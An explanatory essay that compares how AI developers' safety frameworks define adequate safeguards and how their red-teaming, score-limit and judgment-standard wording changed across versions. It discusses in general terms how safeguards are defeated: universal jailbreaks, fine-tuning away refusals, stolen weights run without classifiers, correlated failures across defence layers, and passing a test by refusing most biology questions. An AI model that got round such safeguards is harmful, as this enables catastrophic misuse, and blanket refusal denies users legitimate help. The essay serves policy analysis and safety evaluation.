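# How AI developers' safety policies define adequate safeguards, and how the wording has changed

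## What a safeguard adequacy test consists of

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on severe risks from its own models, such as their use to build biological weapons or break into computer networks. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, began publishing these frameworks in 2023. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that September and credited the idea to ARC Evals, a model-testing group now called METR. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve such frameworks, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

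Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and on how they test them. A framework is a set of promises about both, made before the dangerous model exists. It must include an adequacy test, which is the condition the safeguards have to meet before the company can release the model or train it further.

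### If a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place

In a safety framework, a developer promises stronger safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential.

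Suppose a developer has just trained a model and wants to sell access to it. Its staff first test what the model can do without safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes "early warning evaluations" for this purpose, which are meant to alert the company before a model reaches the threshold, so that it has time to prepare. If the model would be of little use to someone trying to make a biological weapon, the biological-weapons promise requires nothing more of the company. If the model would be of real use, the "then" half of the promise applies.

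For the biological threshold, the "then" half consists of deployment safeguards and security safeguards. Deployment safeguards stop users from getting catastrophic help from the released model. They include training the model to refuse, running classifiers (separate models that block dangerous requests and answers), monitoring use, and vetting researchers who need an exemption. Security safeguards stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They matter because a thief can run the model without the classifiers and train away the refusals. Anthropic calls its package of both kinds at this threshold AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It modelled the levels loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

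After installing a classifier, a developer has a second decision to make, about whether the classifier works. The contents page of the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists a capability assessment and decision, then a safeguards assessment and decision, then either continued deployment and scaling or restrictions on both. The adequacy test is part of the safeguards decision. In the example, the developer already knows that its model could help a weapon maker and has installed its classifiers, but it still has to establish that a weapon maker could not get past them.

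The same conditional requirement can apply before release. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The difference mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI decided that a model called Astra might have Critical cyberattack capability. The company reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that many Astra workloads were on hold until it could move them into more secure environments.

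### The parts of an adequacy test

An adequacy test has seven elements: what the testers measure, which attacker they stand in for, how much effort they spend, the pass mark, who decides, what follows from a failure, and what the company publishes. An invented clause shows how much hangs on each of them:

> Before releasing a model that crosses the biological threshold, the company will pay ten outside biologists to attack it for 20 hours each through an ordinary customer account. It will release the model only if none of them gets a complete answer to any of 30 listed questions about making a weapon. The head of safety will certify the result, and the company will publish it within 30 days.

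This clause covers red-teaming, testing in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would. It measures whether attackers get dangerous answers. A clause that measured the share of harmful requests the classifier blocks would look similar but be much easier to meet. A classifier can block 99% of a fixed list of requests and still be defeated by one universal jailbreak, a form of input that gets the model to answer most of the requests its safeguards should block.

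The attacker in the clause is a biologist with a customer account. Biologists know what to ask and can tell a useful answer from a wrong one, but they may be poor at tricking a language model, whereas a team of skilled jailbreakers might get past the safeguards in an afternoon. If the clause named a foreign intelligence service that steals the weights, the classifiers would be irrelevant and the test would assess how well the developer secures the weights.

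Effort is the easiest element to overlook. If the safeguards have a flaw that takes a tester 1,000 hours to find on average, with the same chance of finding it in every hour, the probability that nobody finds it in *t* hours is *e*^(−*t*/1000). Ten people testing for 20 hours each spend 200 hours in total, which gives a probability of about 82%, so the flawed model will probably pass. With 2,000 hours of testing, the probability falls to about 14%. If attackers spend a combined 10,000 hours on the model after release, they will almost certainly find the flaw. A promise that red-teamers will fail therefore means little unless it indicates how much effort they will make.

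The clause sets the pass mark at zero complete answers, so every extra hour of testing makes the test harder to pass. That would not be true if the mark were "success in no more than 2% of attempts", because more attempts measure the success rate more precisely without raising it. If the mark were "no serious risk", testers would have nothing to count, and someone would have to decide what is serious.

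It matters a great deal who decides whether safeguards meet a standard such as "no serious risk", because the head of safety and an outside institute could look at the same evidence and disagree. Who decides makes little difference when the standard is zero answers, provided the testing was honest, since both would count the same answers. In the current frameworks, company insiders decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination, and at OpenAI, the leadership does so on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group.

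In the invented clause, the words "release the model only if" mean that a failed test blocks the model's first release. If the clause instead read "if any tester succeeds, the company will strengthen its safeguards", the company could patch the flaw and release the model without testing again. The "only if" wording does not cover further training, or a model already on sale when someone gets past its safeguards.

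People outside the company can tell whether it kept its word only if it publishes the test results. Without the last sentence of the clause, customers and governments would learn that a model had been released but not how the test had gone. Companies usually publish only part of this information. Anthropic, for example, publishes a Risk Report, its assessment of the overall risk from its models, every three to six months with some passages removed. Since July 2026, its policy has required it to disclose that each removal exists.

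### Running a test, passing it, and concluding that risk is acceptable

If one of the biologists in the invented clause gets a complete answer on the third day, what the company may do next depends on which of three promises it made.

If the developer promised only to run the test, it has kept its promise once the ten biologists finish, and it can release the model the following week with the flaw unfixed. If it promised to pass the test, it cannot release the model until the safeguards hold. If it promised to release the model only after concluding that the risk is acceptable, the failure is one piece of evidence among several. The head of safety might conclude that the risk is acceptable because the trick takes rare skill, monitoring would catch anyone who used it twice, and the answer leaves out the hardest part of the work. That reasoning might be right, but either way the release would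 be consistent with the promise.

The promises are easy to confuse because they all involve the same activity. "We red-team our models before release" is a promise to run a test, but a reader could take it as an assurance that the models withstand red-teaming. Anthropic made this distinction when it announced its first RSP. It described a commitment not to deploy ASL-3 models if world-class red-teamers found any meaningful catastrophic misuse risk, "in contrast to merely a commitment to perform red-teaming".

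Promises about testing and promises to reach a conclusion also differ in what it takes to show a breach. An outsider can establish from records that a company skipped a test or released a model after it failed one. A wrong conclusion is not in itself a breach of a promise to reach one, so the outsider would need evidence that nobody reached the conclusion or that the people who signed it did not believe it.

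### Rules and standards

Lawyers draw a related distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, because the lawmaker set the limit in advance and a court only has to find out how fast the car was going. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable, given the fog, the traffic and the state of the road. Rules are easier to apply and make it clearer beforehand what the law requires, but standards fit individual cases better, including ones that the drafters of a rule did not foresee.

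An outcome test is an adequacy test that a company meets only if a stated result occurs, such as red-teamers failing to bypass the safeguards. A judgment standard is one that a company meets when a named person or body concludes that risk is low enough. The first works like a legal rule and the second like a legal standard.

Developers have a reasonable case for judgment standards, because a test written in 2023 for the models of 2026 could easily have measured the wrong thing. Looking back on the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of capability evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. That broke a rule without making anyone noticeably less safe, and the company concluded that its policy needed more flexibility. By 2026 it considered a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" for future safeguards, and thought a developer should instead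 have to make a strong argument that risk is low.

The analogy with law fails because the company bound by a framework's standard also applies it, whereas a driver does not decide whether their own speed was reasonable. The flexibility therefore goes to the party whose conduct is in question. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Google DeepMind itself acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the safeguards sections in OpenAI's second version generally give no level of assurance, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is that the framework lacks a pass mark, one of the seven elements.

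Anthropic partly concedes this point in its 2026 policy. It writes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and that the best remedy is probably for third parties to determine which safety arguments are adequate. A judgment standard would then work much more like a legal standard, but the frameworks do not yet give any third party that power.

A clause can mix the two types. Anthropic's first policy required that red-teamers find no "meaningful" risk, and somebody has to decide what is meaningful. The second version still required models to pass intensive red-teaming before general release, but made this part of a broader assessment of whether the safeguards were adequate. The table classifies each version by whether a result or a conclusion ultimately determines adequacy.

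### The versions compared

| Developer | Version | Date | Type of adequacy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Outcome test |
| Anthropic | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Judgment standard that includes a red-teaming result |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | As 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | As 2.0 |
| Anthropic | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Judgment standard |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Judgment standard |
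| Anthropic | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Judgment standard |
| Anthropic | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Judgment standard |
| Anthropic | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Judgment standard |
| OpenAI | Beta | 18 December 2023 | Outcome test (a limit on a risk score) |
| OpenAI | 2 | 15 April 2025 | Judgment standard |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Graded levels of safeguards, no stated pass mark |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Judgment standard |
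| Google DeepMind | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Judgment standard |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Judgment standard |

Anthropic updated its policy four times between April and July 2026, changing thresholds, outside review and publication rules, but not the type of test. Google DeepMind still listed version 3.1 of its policy as the newest at the end of July 2026.

OpenAI's framework is the one most clearly changing. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with new laws in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. On 18 August it announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework itself, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, the company designated Astra its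 first model at the Critical level. The announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, still linked to the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework.

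## Red-teaming as a pass-or-fail test

### The test of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's RSP came close to the invented clause about ten biologists. Before the company released a model with ASL-3 capabilities, world-class experts had to attack the deployment thoroughly, together with prompt engineers, who specialise in wording inputs to language models. The experts had to "fail to elicit" information that would significantly enable a catastrophe.

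Anthropic promised to pass the red-teaming test, not just to run it. It wrote that meeting its higher safety levels might require a "demonstrated inability to elicit catastrophic risks during red-teaming". If expert red-teamers did elicit such risks, the company would have to delay the release. It expected this requirement to become a "difficult, binding" constraint within a year or two.

A model could pass even if the experts extracted some dangerous information, provided that its "sophistication, accuracy, usefulness, detail, and frequency" stayed below the level that significantly enables catastrophic misuse. Presumably a model could give one correct fact about a pathogen and still pass, but would fail if it reliably corrected a user's failed experiments. Cases in between would require judgment. In the same document, Anthropic also worded the standard as red-teaming that "finds no risk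 of catastrophe", which is stricter, and as "no practically important catastrophic misuse".

The conditions of the test were more definite. The experts would attack the model with its refusal training and misuse detection in place, to find out whether it could cause harm in realistic use. They had to cover at least cybersecurity and the most extreme chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Anthropic expected this to take "at least many dozens of hours" per topic, by specialists in these threats and not by students or generalists. It might also run controlled experiments comparing how far two groups with an attacker's level of skill got, one with the model and one without. Dozens of hours is a lot of expert labour, but testing of that length would usually miss a flaw that takes 1,000 hours to find on average.

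The test also had to cover every way of using the model. If customers could fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or download its weights, the red-teamers had to attack it by those routes too, and the model still had to pass. Anthropic admitted that this might be "difficult or impossible", since fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. In practice, the requirement came close to banning the publication of an ASL-3 model's weights.

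Anthropic also made several narrower promises alongside the test. It would run classifiers to detect misuse, and keep the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days in case of an emergency. It would log internal use for the same period and watch the logs for abnormal activity. It would exchange information about vulnerabilities with other AI companies. It would also promptly fix any jailbreak it learned of that could enable catastrophic harm, "e.g. 50% of the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur". By that example, if an attacker would need at least 20 days to get from the jailbreak to a weapon, Anthropic would have ten days to patch it. The 30-day minimum was a fixed rule that anyone with access to the logs could check.

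### The seven criteria of 2024

Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, replaced the test with seven criteria for showing that Anthropic's safeguards made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Anthropic had to map the ways an attacker could misuse the model, build several layers of defence, red-team the system, fix compromises quickly and monitor the system after release. It also had to set terms for trusted users who got a version with weaker safeguards, and document how models that ran on a partner's systems met the other criteria.

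Red-teaming thus became one of seven criteria. The new wording requires it to demonstrate that attackers with realistic access and resources are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that "greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm relative to other available tools".

| Element | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | World-class experts with prompt engineers | Not specified | Dropped |
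| Effort | Many dozens of hours per topic expected | A footnote declines to set hours | Dropped |
| Topics | At least CBRN and cybersecurity | The capability that crossed the threshold | Narrowed |
| Result | Experts "fail to elicit" | Attackers "highly unlikely" to "consistently elicit" | Softened |
| Seriousness | "Significantly enables" catastrophic misuse | "Greatly increases" ability, relative to other tools | Softened |
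| Access | Every mode of access | Generally accessible systems, with separate terms for trusted users | Narrowed |
| Logs | At least 30 days | "Any necessary retention" | Number dropped |
| Patching | Promptly after a report, for example in half the time to harm | Promptly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in an attacker's ability | Example dropped, duty to detect added |
| Disclosure to other AI companies | Required | Not among the criteria | Dropped |
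| Threat modelling | Not among the deployment measures | A "compelling case" that the map of threats is sufficient | Added |
| Monitoring evidence | Not specified in advance | Specified in advance, with regular review | Added |
| If the showing fails | Delay deployment | Restrict deployment, with interim measures allowed | Kept, with an exception |

"Fail" describes a result that everyone present at the test can see, whereas testers have to infer what attackers would be "highly unlikely" to manage after release. "Consistently" allows for a jailbreak that works only now and then, although the first version partly allowed for this by counting the frequency of dangerous answers.

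The phrase "relative to other available tools" could also make the red-teaming test easier to pass as rivals' safeguards get worse. In 2023, Anthropic defined ASL-3 models by comparison with search engines and textbooks, and a footnote excluded other companies' language models from the baseline. Version 2.0 compared capabilities with the online resources of 2023, but it put no date on the "other available tools" in the red-teaming criterion. Read literally, the phrase could include a rival's poorly protected chatbot. Anthropic may not have intended this, but the criterion doesn't rule it out.

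When version 2.0 narrowed the topics, it put cyberattack capabilities on a list for further investigation and fixed no safeguards for them in advance. This removed the earlier promise that experts would try and fail to get help with cyberattacks.

The most consequential change is in a footnote, where Anthropic wrote that the criterion does not specify the number of hours, the level of access or the "pass-fail criteria", because a principled threshold depends on other factors, such as how well the company monitors the model and how fast it responds to jailbreaks. Yet in the change log at the end of the same document, Anthropic wrote that for general access "we still require passing intensive red-teaming". The two statements are compatible only if someone sets the pass mark later. That would be the job of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the company's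 internal Safeguards Report shows that it has met the standard. Anthropic kept the seven criteria and the footnote in version 2.2 of May 2025, so they applied when it launched its first ASL-3 model that month. Version 3 replaced them in 2026.

Version 2.0 is stricter than the first version in some respects. The first version required Anthropic to patch a jailbreak once somebody informed the company of it. Under version 2.0, Anthropic has to show before release that it will identify compromises and fix them in time, so it needs a way to find jailbreaks that nobody reports. The monitoring criterion also requires Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted range of risk. This is a kind of pass mark for the period after release, although Anthropic sets it and the criterion does not require the company to publish it.

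Anthropic's rules for trusted users became looser about who qualified but stricter about what the company had to show. In 2023, Anthropic reserved access to dangerous capabilities for a small number of vetted users, such as cancer researchers, whose work could not be separated from those capabilities. In 2024, it could offer reduced safeguards to trusted users more generally, but it had to demonstrate that other controls, such as vetting and logging, gave "equivalent levels of assurance". The policy has no method for working out how much vetting gives as much assurance as a classifier. Anthropic may also use interim measures when it cannot put the full safeguards in place at once, but these must provide "the same level of assurance", and the policy has no method for judging that either.

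### Anthropic's case for looser requirements

In the change log, Anthropic described the new requirements as "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented the whole update as "more flexible and nuanced". The company had set out most of the reasoning five months earlier, in Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). Put together, the argument has four premises:

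1. AI changes so quickly that a company often cannot define its safeguards in advance, or even the methods for assessing them.
2. If the company fixes the details anyway, they go out of date, and staff spend effort on compliance that would do more good elsewhere.
3. The company can still state its goal in advance, for example that criminals and other non-state attackers should not be able to steal the weights.
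4. A sensible process can establish later whether the safeguards meet the goal. For security, Anthropic suggested detailed lists of controls, review by "disinterested experts" and approval by the board.

The policy should therefore fix the goal and the process, and leave the safeguards open.

Anthropic had some evidence that fixed details can cause problems. It found that its three-month deadline for evaluations led teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests, so it extended the interval to six months. But that rule concerned tests of what models can do. All of Anthropic's models were still below ASL-3 when it replaced the red-teaming test for that level, so it had never run the test and had no experience of it being too rigid.

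The argument also fits some of the changes much better than others. Keeping logs for 30 days and the choice of classifiers are means to an end, and a better detection system might make either pointless. But "experts fail to get seriously dangerous help" was already an outcome. Anthropic dropped both this standard and the rule on logs, but if companies can state their goals in advance, it could have kept the standard.

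The footnote contains a better reason for leaving the pass mark open. A jailbreak that works for an hour before the company notices is less dangerous than one that works for a month, so how many successful jailbreaks a developer can tolerate in testing depends on its monitoring. This is a good argument for applying the mark to the whole system rather than for having none. The policy could, for instance, require that no red team get more than a certain amount of help before the company cuts it off.

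The process Anthropic adopted for deployment safeguards was weaker than the one it had sketched for security in May. Outside experts would comment mainly to improve later rounds, and the board would learn of the decision instead of approving it.

Anthropic had made the main argument for fixing the pass mark beforehand. In May 2024 it wrote of its capability tests that specifying results in advance helps to "avoid production pressures incentivizing the relaxation of standards", even if the thresholds are somewhat crude or arbitrary. This argument applies at least as strongly to a red-teaming test, which the company runs when it has a finished model to sell.

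### What critics made of the change

Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, responded to the new policy in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024). He found the deployment safeguards "more meta", closer to a promise to make a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. He accepted this in itself, because the right safeguards are hard to work out in advance. But he objected that the policy no longer passed what he called the LeCun test, named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who dismisses warnings of catastrophe. A policy passes if it would be sufficient even at a company whose leaders did not take the risk seriously. Stein-Perlman argued that with few specific commitments left, the checks on the decision become very important, and that in this policy they amounted to little more than two executives deciding. He would have preferred strong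 third-party auditing.

In the discussion, a commenter relayed a harsher criticism from SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, that the new policy was weaker and vaguer than the old one. Stein-Perlman thought the deployment standard was weaker, though not hugely, and that SaferAI had overstated how precise the old policy was. Another commenter disagreed about the security standard, pointing out that Anthropic had become more specific about which attackers it must stop and how it would validate its defences. This persuaded Stein-Perlman that committing to particular measures would waste resources when nobody knows which will work best. He added that a strong commitment that doesn't name particular measures requires external auditing.

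His change of mind supports Anthropic's position on log retention and similar details. It does not justify the missing pass mark, because a company can commit to a result without committing to a particular method.

An Anthropic employee wrote in the same discussion that no third party could perform such an audit at the time. A METR employee replied that METR's capacity was limited, but that companies' willingness to share access and information was the bigger bottleneck. If the METR employee is right, the auditing process that the looser wording needs was missing partly because companies were not willing enough to share that access and information.

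### Evidence from performance-based regulation

Governments have faced the same choice for decades. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) summarises a workshop on the subject by researchers and officials from a dozen agencies. A performance standard sets the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose the method, whereas a design standard prescribes the method. Performance standards can be specific or general. For example, a regulator can require a railway to keep vegetation at least three feet from the track, or to keep it from becoming a fire hazard.

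In these terms, the 30-day rule was a design standard, and replacing it did make the policy more outcome-focused. The red-teaming clause was a performance standard from the start. It was fairly tight about who did the testing and loose about what counted as significant help, and Anthropic made it looser throughout. Version 2.0 also added criteria on threat modelling and monitoring, which are largely management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* uses that term for rules that direct an organisation to plan how it will achieve a public goal.

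The research supports Anthropic's reluctance to prescribe safeguards. According to Coglianese and colleagues, regulators might prefer design standards where the risk is high and existing technologies are known to work well, but in 2024 nobody could say that defences against jailbreaks were known to work well. The research gives much less support to loosely defined outcomes. Performance standards work best when somebody can measure performance, as with a sensor in a smokestack. Nuclear accidents are too rare for anyone to measure a company's record of preventing them, so the company has to predict it with models. One participant in the workshop worried that this leads to "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms interpret their models and data to make their own plans look sound when a disinterested examination would find problems. A Safeguards Report also relies on predictions about a rare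 catastrophe, and no regulator reads it before the decision.

The "equivalent assurance" option resembles the equivalency clauses in some regulations, which let a firm opt out of a prescribed design if it can demonstrate comparable performance by other means. A firm using such a clause has to convince the regulator, whereas version 2.0 requires Anthropic to convince its own executives.

Tightly specified tests also have weaknesses. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, lists several in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017). Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. Medicine bottle makers met an early child-resistance standard with caps that adults couldn't open either, so some people left the bottles open, which raised the risk of poisoning. An AI developer facing a fixed red-teaming test could train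 its classifiers on the kinds of questions the testers ask, or pass by making its model refuse most biology questions. Anthropic's broader list of criteria offers some protection against both.

None of this shows which wording works better. Coglianese and colleagues searched for systematic studies comparing performance standards with the alternatives and found none. Coglianese wrote in 2017 that we still know surprisingly little about how performance standards work in practice.

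### What 300 failed attempts show

How much a pass would have shown depends partly on statistics. Suppose red-teamers try 300 times to get dangerous help from a model and fail every time. At ten minutes per attempt, that is 50 hours of work, roughly the scale Anthropic had in mind for each topic in 2023.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance drops to 5%. Medical researchers use the same calculation when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the solution:

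*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 300, this comes to 0.99%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the answer is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. It may well be lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that observing no events does not show that a treatment never causes harm, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked.

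A success rate of 1% can lead to many successes when attempts are easy to repeat. An attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and 10,000 attempts across all users would produce about 100 successes on average. To bring the upper limit down to 0.01%, the red team would need 30,000 consecutive failures, which would take 5,000 hours at the same pace.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues more generally that, for any testing budget, there is a rate of harm below which a clean result carries no useful information about safety, however varied the prompts. For harms rarer than that, it recommends that the field rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. This supports version 2.0's approach of combining red-teaming with monitoring and rapid fixes. It also undercuts version 1.0's claim that red-teaming could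 find "no risk of catastrophe", since several dozen hours of failed attempts cannot establish that.

### Attackers who adapt

The rule of three applies only when attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. People's attempts to break a system meet neither condition, so the rule's estimate can be too high or too low.

Testers repeat themselves, so their attempts are not all independent. If ten red-teamers each try one idea in 30 wordings, and the wordings of each idea either all succeed or all fail, the team has made 10 independent attempts rather than 300, and the formula gives an upper limit of 26%. A skilled attacker, however, learns from each refusal and changes approach. Thirty failed attempts by such an attacker are probably more informative than 30 unrelated failures, but the formula cannot be used to calculate how much more. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*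 describes the effect of adaptive methods on rare harms as the most important open question for its results. *The Same Zero* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, makes a related point: two systems with the same zero success rate can offer different guarantees.

Attackers also learn from one another, so a model has no single true success rate for a test to estimate. The rate may be close to zero before anyone discovers a universal jailbreak. Once somebody posts the jailbreak online, the rate may be close to 100% for everyone who copies it, until the developer patches it.

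The several layers of defence in version 2.0 also involve an assumption of independence. Four layers that each miss 10% of attacks let through only one attack in 10,000 if they fail independently, but one in ten if they all miss the same attacks. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on safeguards for generative AI, calls independence between layers "an engineering aspiration" and notes that layers sharing training data or base models fail together. Anthropic's planned safeguards in October 2024 had some of this overlap, since it meant to update its real-time classifiers with data from its slower monitoring system. The updates should improve the classifiers, but the new data will not include attacks that the monitoring misses.

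Under the 2023 wording, then, a failed test gave much stronger grounds for blocking a release than a clean result gave for allowing one. A single expert who extracted a full set of usable instructions would have been enough to block it, whatever the statistics. Anthropic also did not say how much new testing must follow a patch. This matters because a company that patches each hole as testers find it will eventually get a clean round, and only the attempts made since the last patch count as evidence about the system it releases.

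The 2024 wording rightly concerns what real attackers could do, but whether safeguards pass depends on assumptions that the criterion leaves open. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 1% of attempts, and monitoring closes an account after 20 attempts. Each account then has an 18% chance of yielding at least one answer. If making a weapon takes 30 separate answers and each is equally hard to get, the attacker needs about 3,000 attempts and 150 accounts, and Anthropic could reasonably conclude that nobody will "consistently elicit" help. But if the first success reveals a universal jailbreak, the other 29 answers take few further attempts, and a handful of accounts may be enough, even though the red team's record could look the same in both cases.

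## Score limits and the "sufficiently minimize" standard

### The score limit of 2023

Three months after Anthropic promised that its red-teamers would fail, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) introduced a different kind of outcome test. OpenAI committed to grading its models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. Each model would get two scores in each category, one without safeguards (pre-mitigation) and one with them (post-mitigation). Under the framework, "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". Models could be trained further only if their post-mitigation score was "high" or below.

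OpenAI published a definition of each grade, which made the limit fairly concrete. In the CBRN category, a medium model gives experts meaningfully better help with making a known weapon. A high model gives such help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, or enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat. OpenAI could therefore release a model that helped experts make a known weapon, but not one that gave the same help to people with only basic training. In cybersecurity, a medium model might more than double the speed at which hackers carry out key tasks, while a high model could find and exploit valuable flaws in well-defended systems on its own.

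To get the two scores, staff would first evaluate the model without safeguards, using tailored prompts and fine-tuning it for the misuse in question to see the worst it could do. They would then repeat the evaluations with the safeguards in place, again looking for the "worst known case". OpenAI illustrated this with an invented scorecard. One entry describes a model that can complete some jobs on the freelance marketplace Fiverr with assistance. After mitigations, its success rate drops to 0%, which helps lower its autonomy score from medium to low. Another entry compares the instructions biology students write for developing a dangerous pathogen when they use only a search engine and when they also use an OpenAI model.

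The percentages in the scorecard are mostly placeholders such as "X%", and OpenAI called its thresholds speculative. Deciding when help was "meaningfully improved" also required judgment. The company's Preparedness team would run the evaluations, an internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would review them, and the leadership would make the final decision, which the board could reverse. The limit is therefore softer than it first appears, but an outsider who saw the results could compare them with the published definitions and argue that a "medium" should have been a "high". OpenAI also promised that independent third parties would audit the evaluations, by reproducing the results or reviewing the methods, at intervals that the SAG would set. In an example scenario, it added the condition "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

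The beta was inconsistent about how firm the limit was. In one passage, OpenAI wrote only that it was "aiming to keep" post-mitigation risk at medium or below.

### The "flawed approach"

OpenAI abolished the post-mitigation score in April 2025. The change log in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company was "moving beyond the flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model" and would instead assess each safeguard more thoroughly.

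It did not explain the flaw, but one obvious possibility is that refusals can lower a model's score without removing its knowledge. Suppose an unprotected model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions about growing a pathogen. After refusal training, it refuses all 100 and scores zero, but a user with a good jailbreak may still be able to get the 80 answers. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it complies with requests, so testers also have to try to bypass the refusals to find out whether they hold.

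The score can also overstate risk. If monitoring leads OpenAI to close an attacker's account within an hour, or identity checks keep strangers from opening one, the model's answers to the 100 questions stay the same, so a well-protected model could keep a high score. The beta allowed OpenAI to count restricting a model to trusted parties as a mitigation, but that restriction would not change the answers either.

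The reason holds well for automated question sets but less well for trials with people, which the beta also envisaged. If biology students try to write the instructions with the safeguarded model and can use any jailbreak they find, the result is close to a direct measurement of what attackers of that skill would get. The sample scorecard also called for the "best known capability elicitation techniques" on the safeguarded model, and those can reasonably include jailbreaks. Staff who followed that instruction would not have given a model a low score just because it refused plain requests.

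Even where the criticism is right, it concerns what testers measure and gives no reason to drop the score limit. OpenAI could have kept the limit and changed the method, for example by releasing a model only if red-teamers with a stated budget could not get it to give beginners the help that defined "high". The second version lists red-teaming that measures "success per resources" as possible evidence, so OpenAI had a suitable method in mind. But it replaced the limit with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

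Like Anthropic, OpenAI made this change before it had much experience with the old test. It wrote in the same document that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. So no release had yet depended on safeguards to lower a model's score in those areas.

### From threat path to final decision

Under version 2, a decision to release a dangerous model goes through seven steps:

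1. **Capability.** Staff run automated evaluations on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The SAG decides whether the model has reached a threshold. For biology, "High" means that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to create a known threat.
2. **Threat paths.** Staff identify the plausible ways in which the planned release could lead to severe harm. A terrorist might, for instance, consult the model to debug the development of a biological weapon.
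3. **Safeguards.** For each path, they identify safeguards that exist or that the company should build.
4. **Efficacy.** For each safeguard, they choose a way to measure how well it works, and an "efficacy threshold".
5. **Safeguards Report.** They compile the threat paths, the safeguards matched to each, details of how effective these are, an assessment of the residual risk, and any notable limitations of the information.
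6. **The SAG's finding.** The SAG weighs this report together with the model's capabilities, the threat model and the risk from other developers' releases. It can find that it is confident the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend changes.
7. **Leadership's decision.** The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, approves or rejects the recommendation.

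The fourth step comes closest to a pass mark, and it goes further than Anthropic's seven criteria of 2024, which included something similar only for monitoring. But OpenAI did not specify who sets the threshold, whether they must set it before seeing any results, or what happens if a safeguard fails to meet it. The required contents of the Safeguards Report don't include thresholds either.

Suppose the staff decide that a classifier must block 95% of dangerous biology requests, but it blocks only 88% in testing. The SAG could still conclude, perhaps correctly, that the risk is sufficiently minimized because the monitoring is very good. OpenAI promises to publish information about the safeguards on a model above the High threshold, with redactions where necessary, but that promise doesn't require it to disclose that the classifier missed its target.

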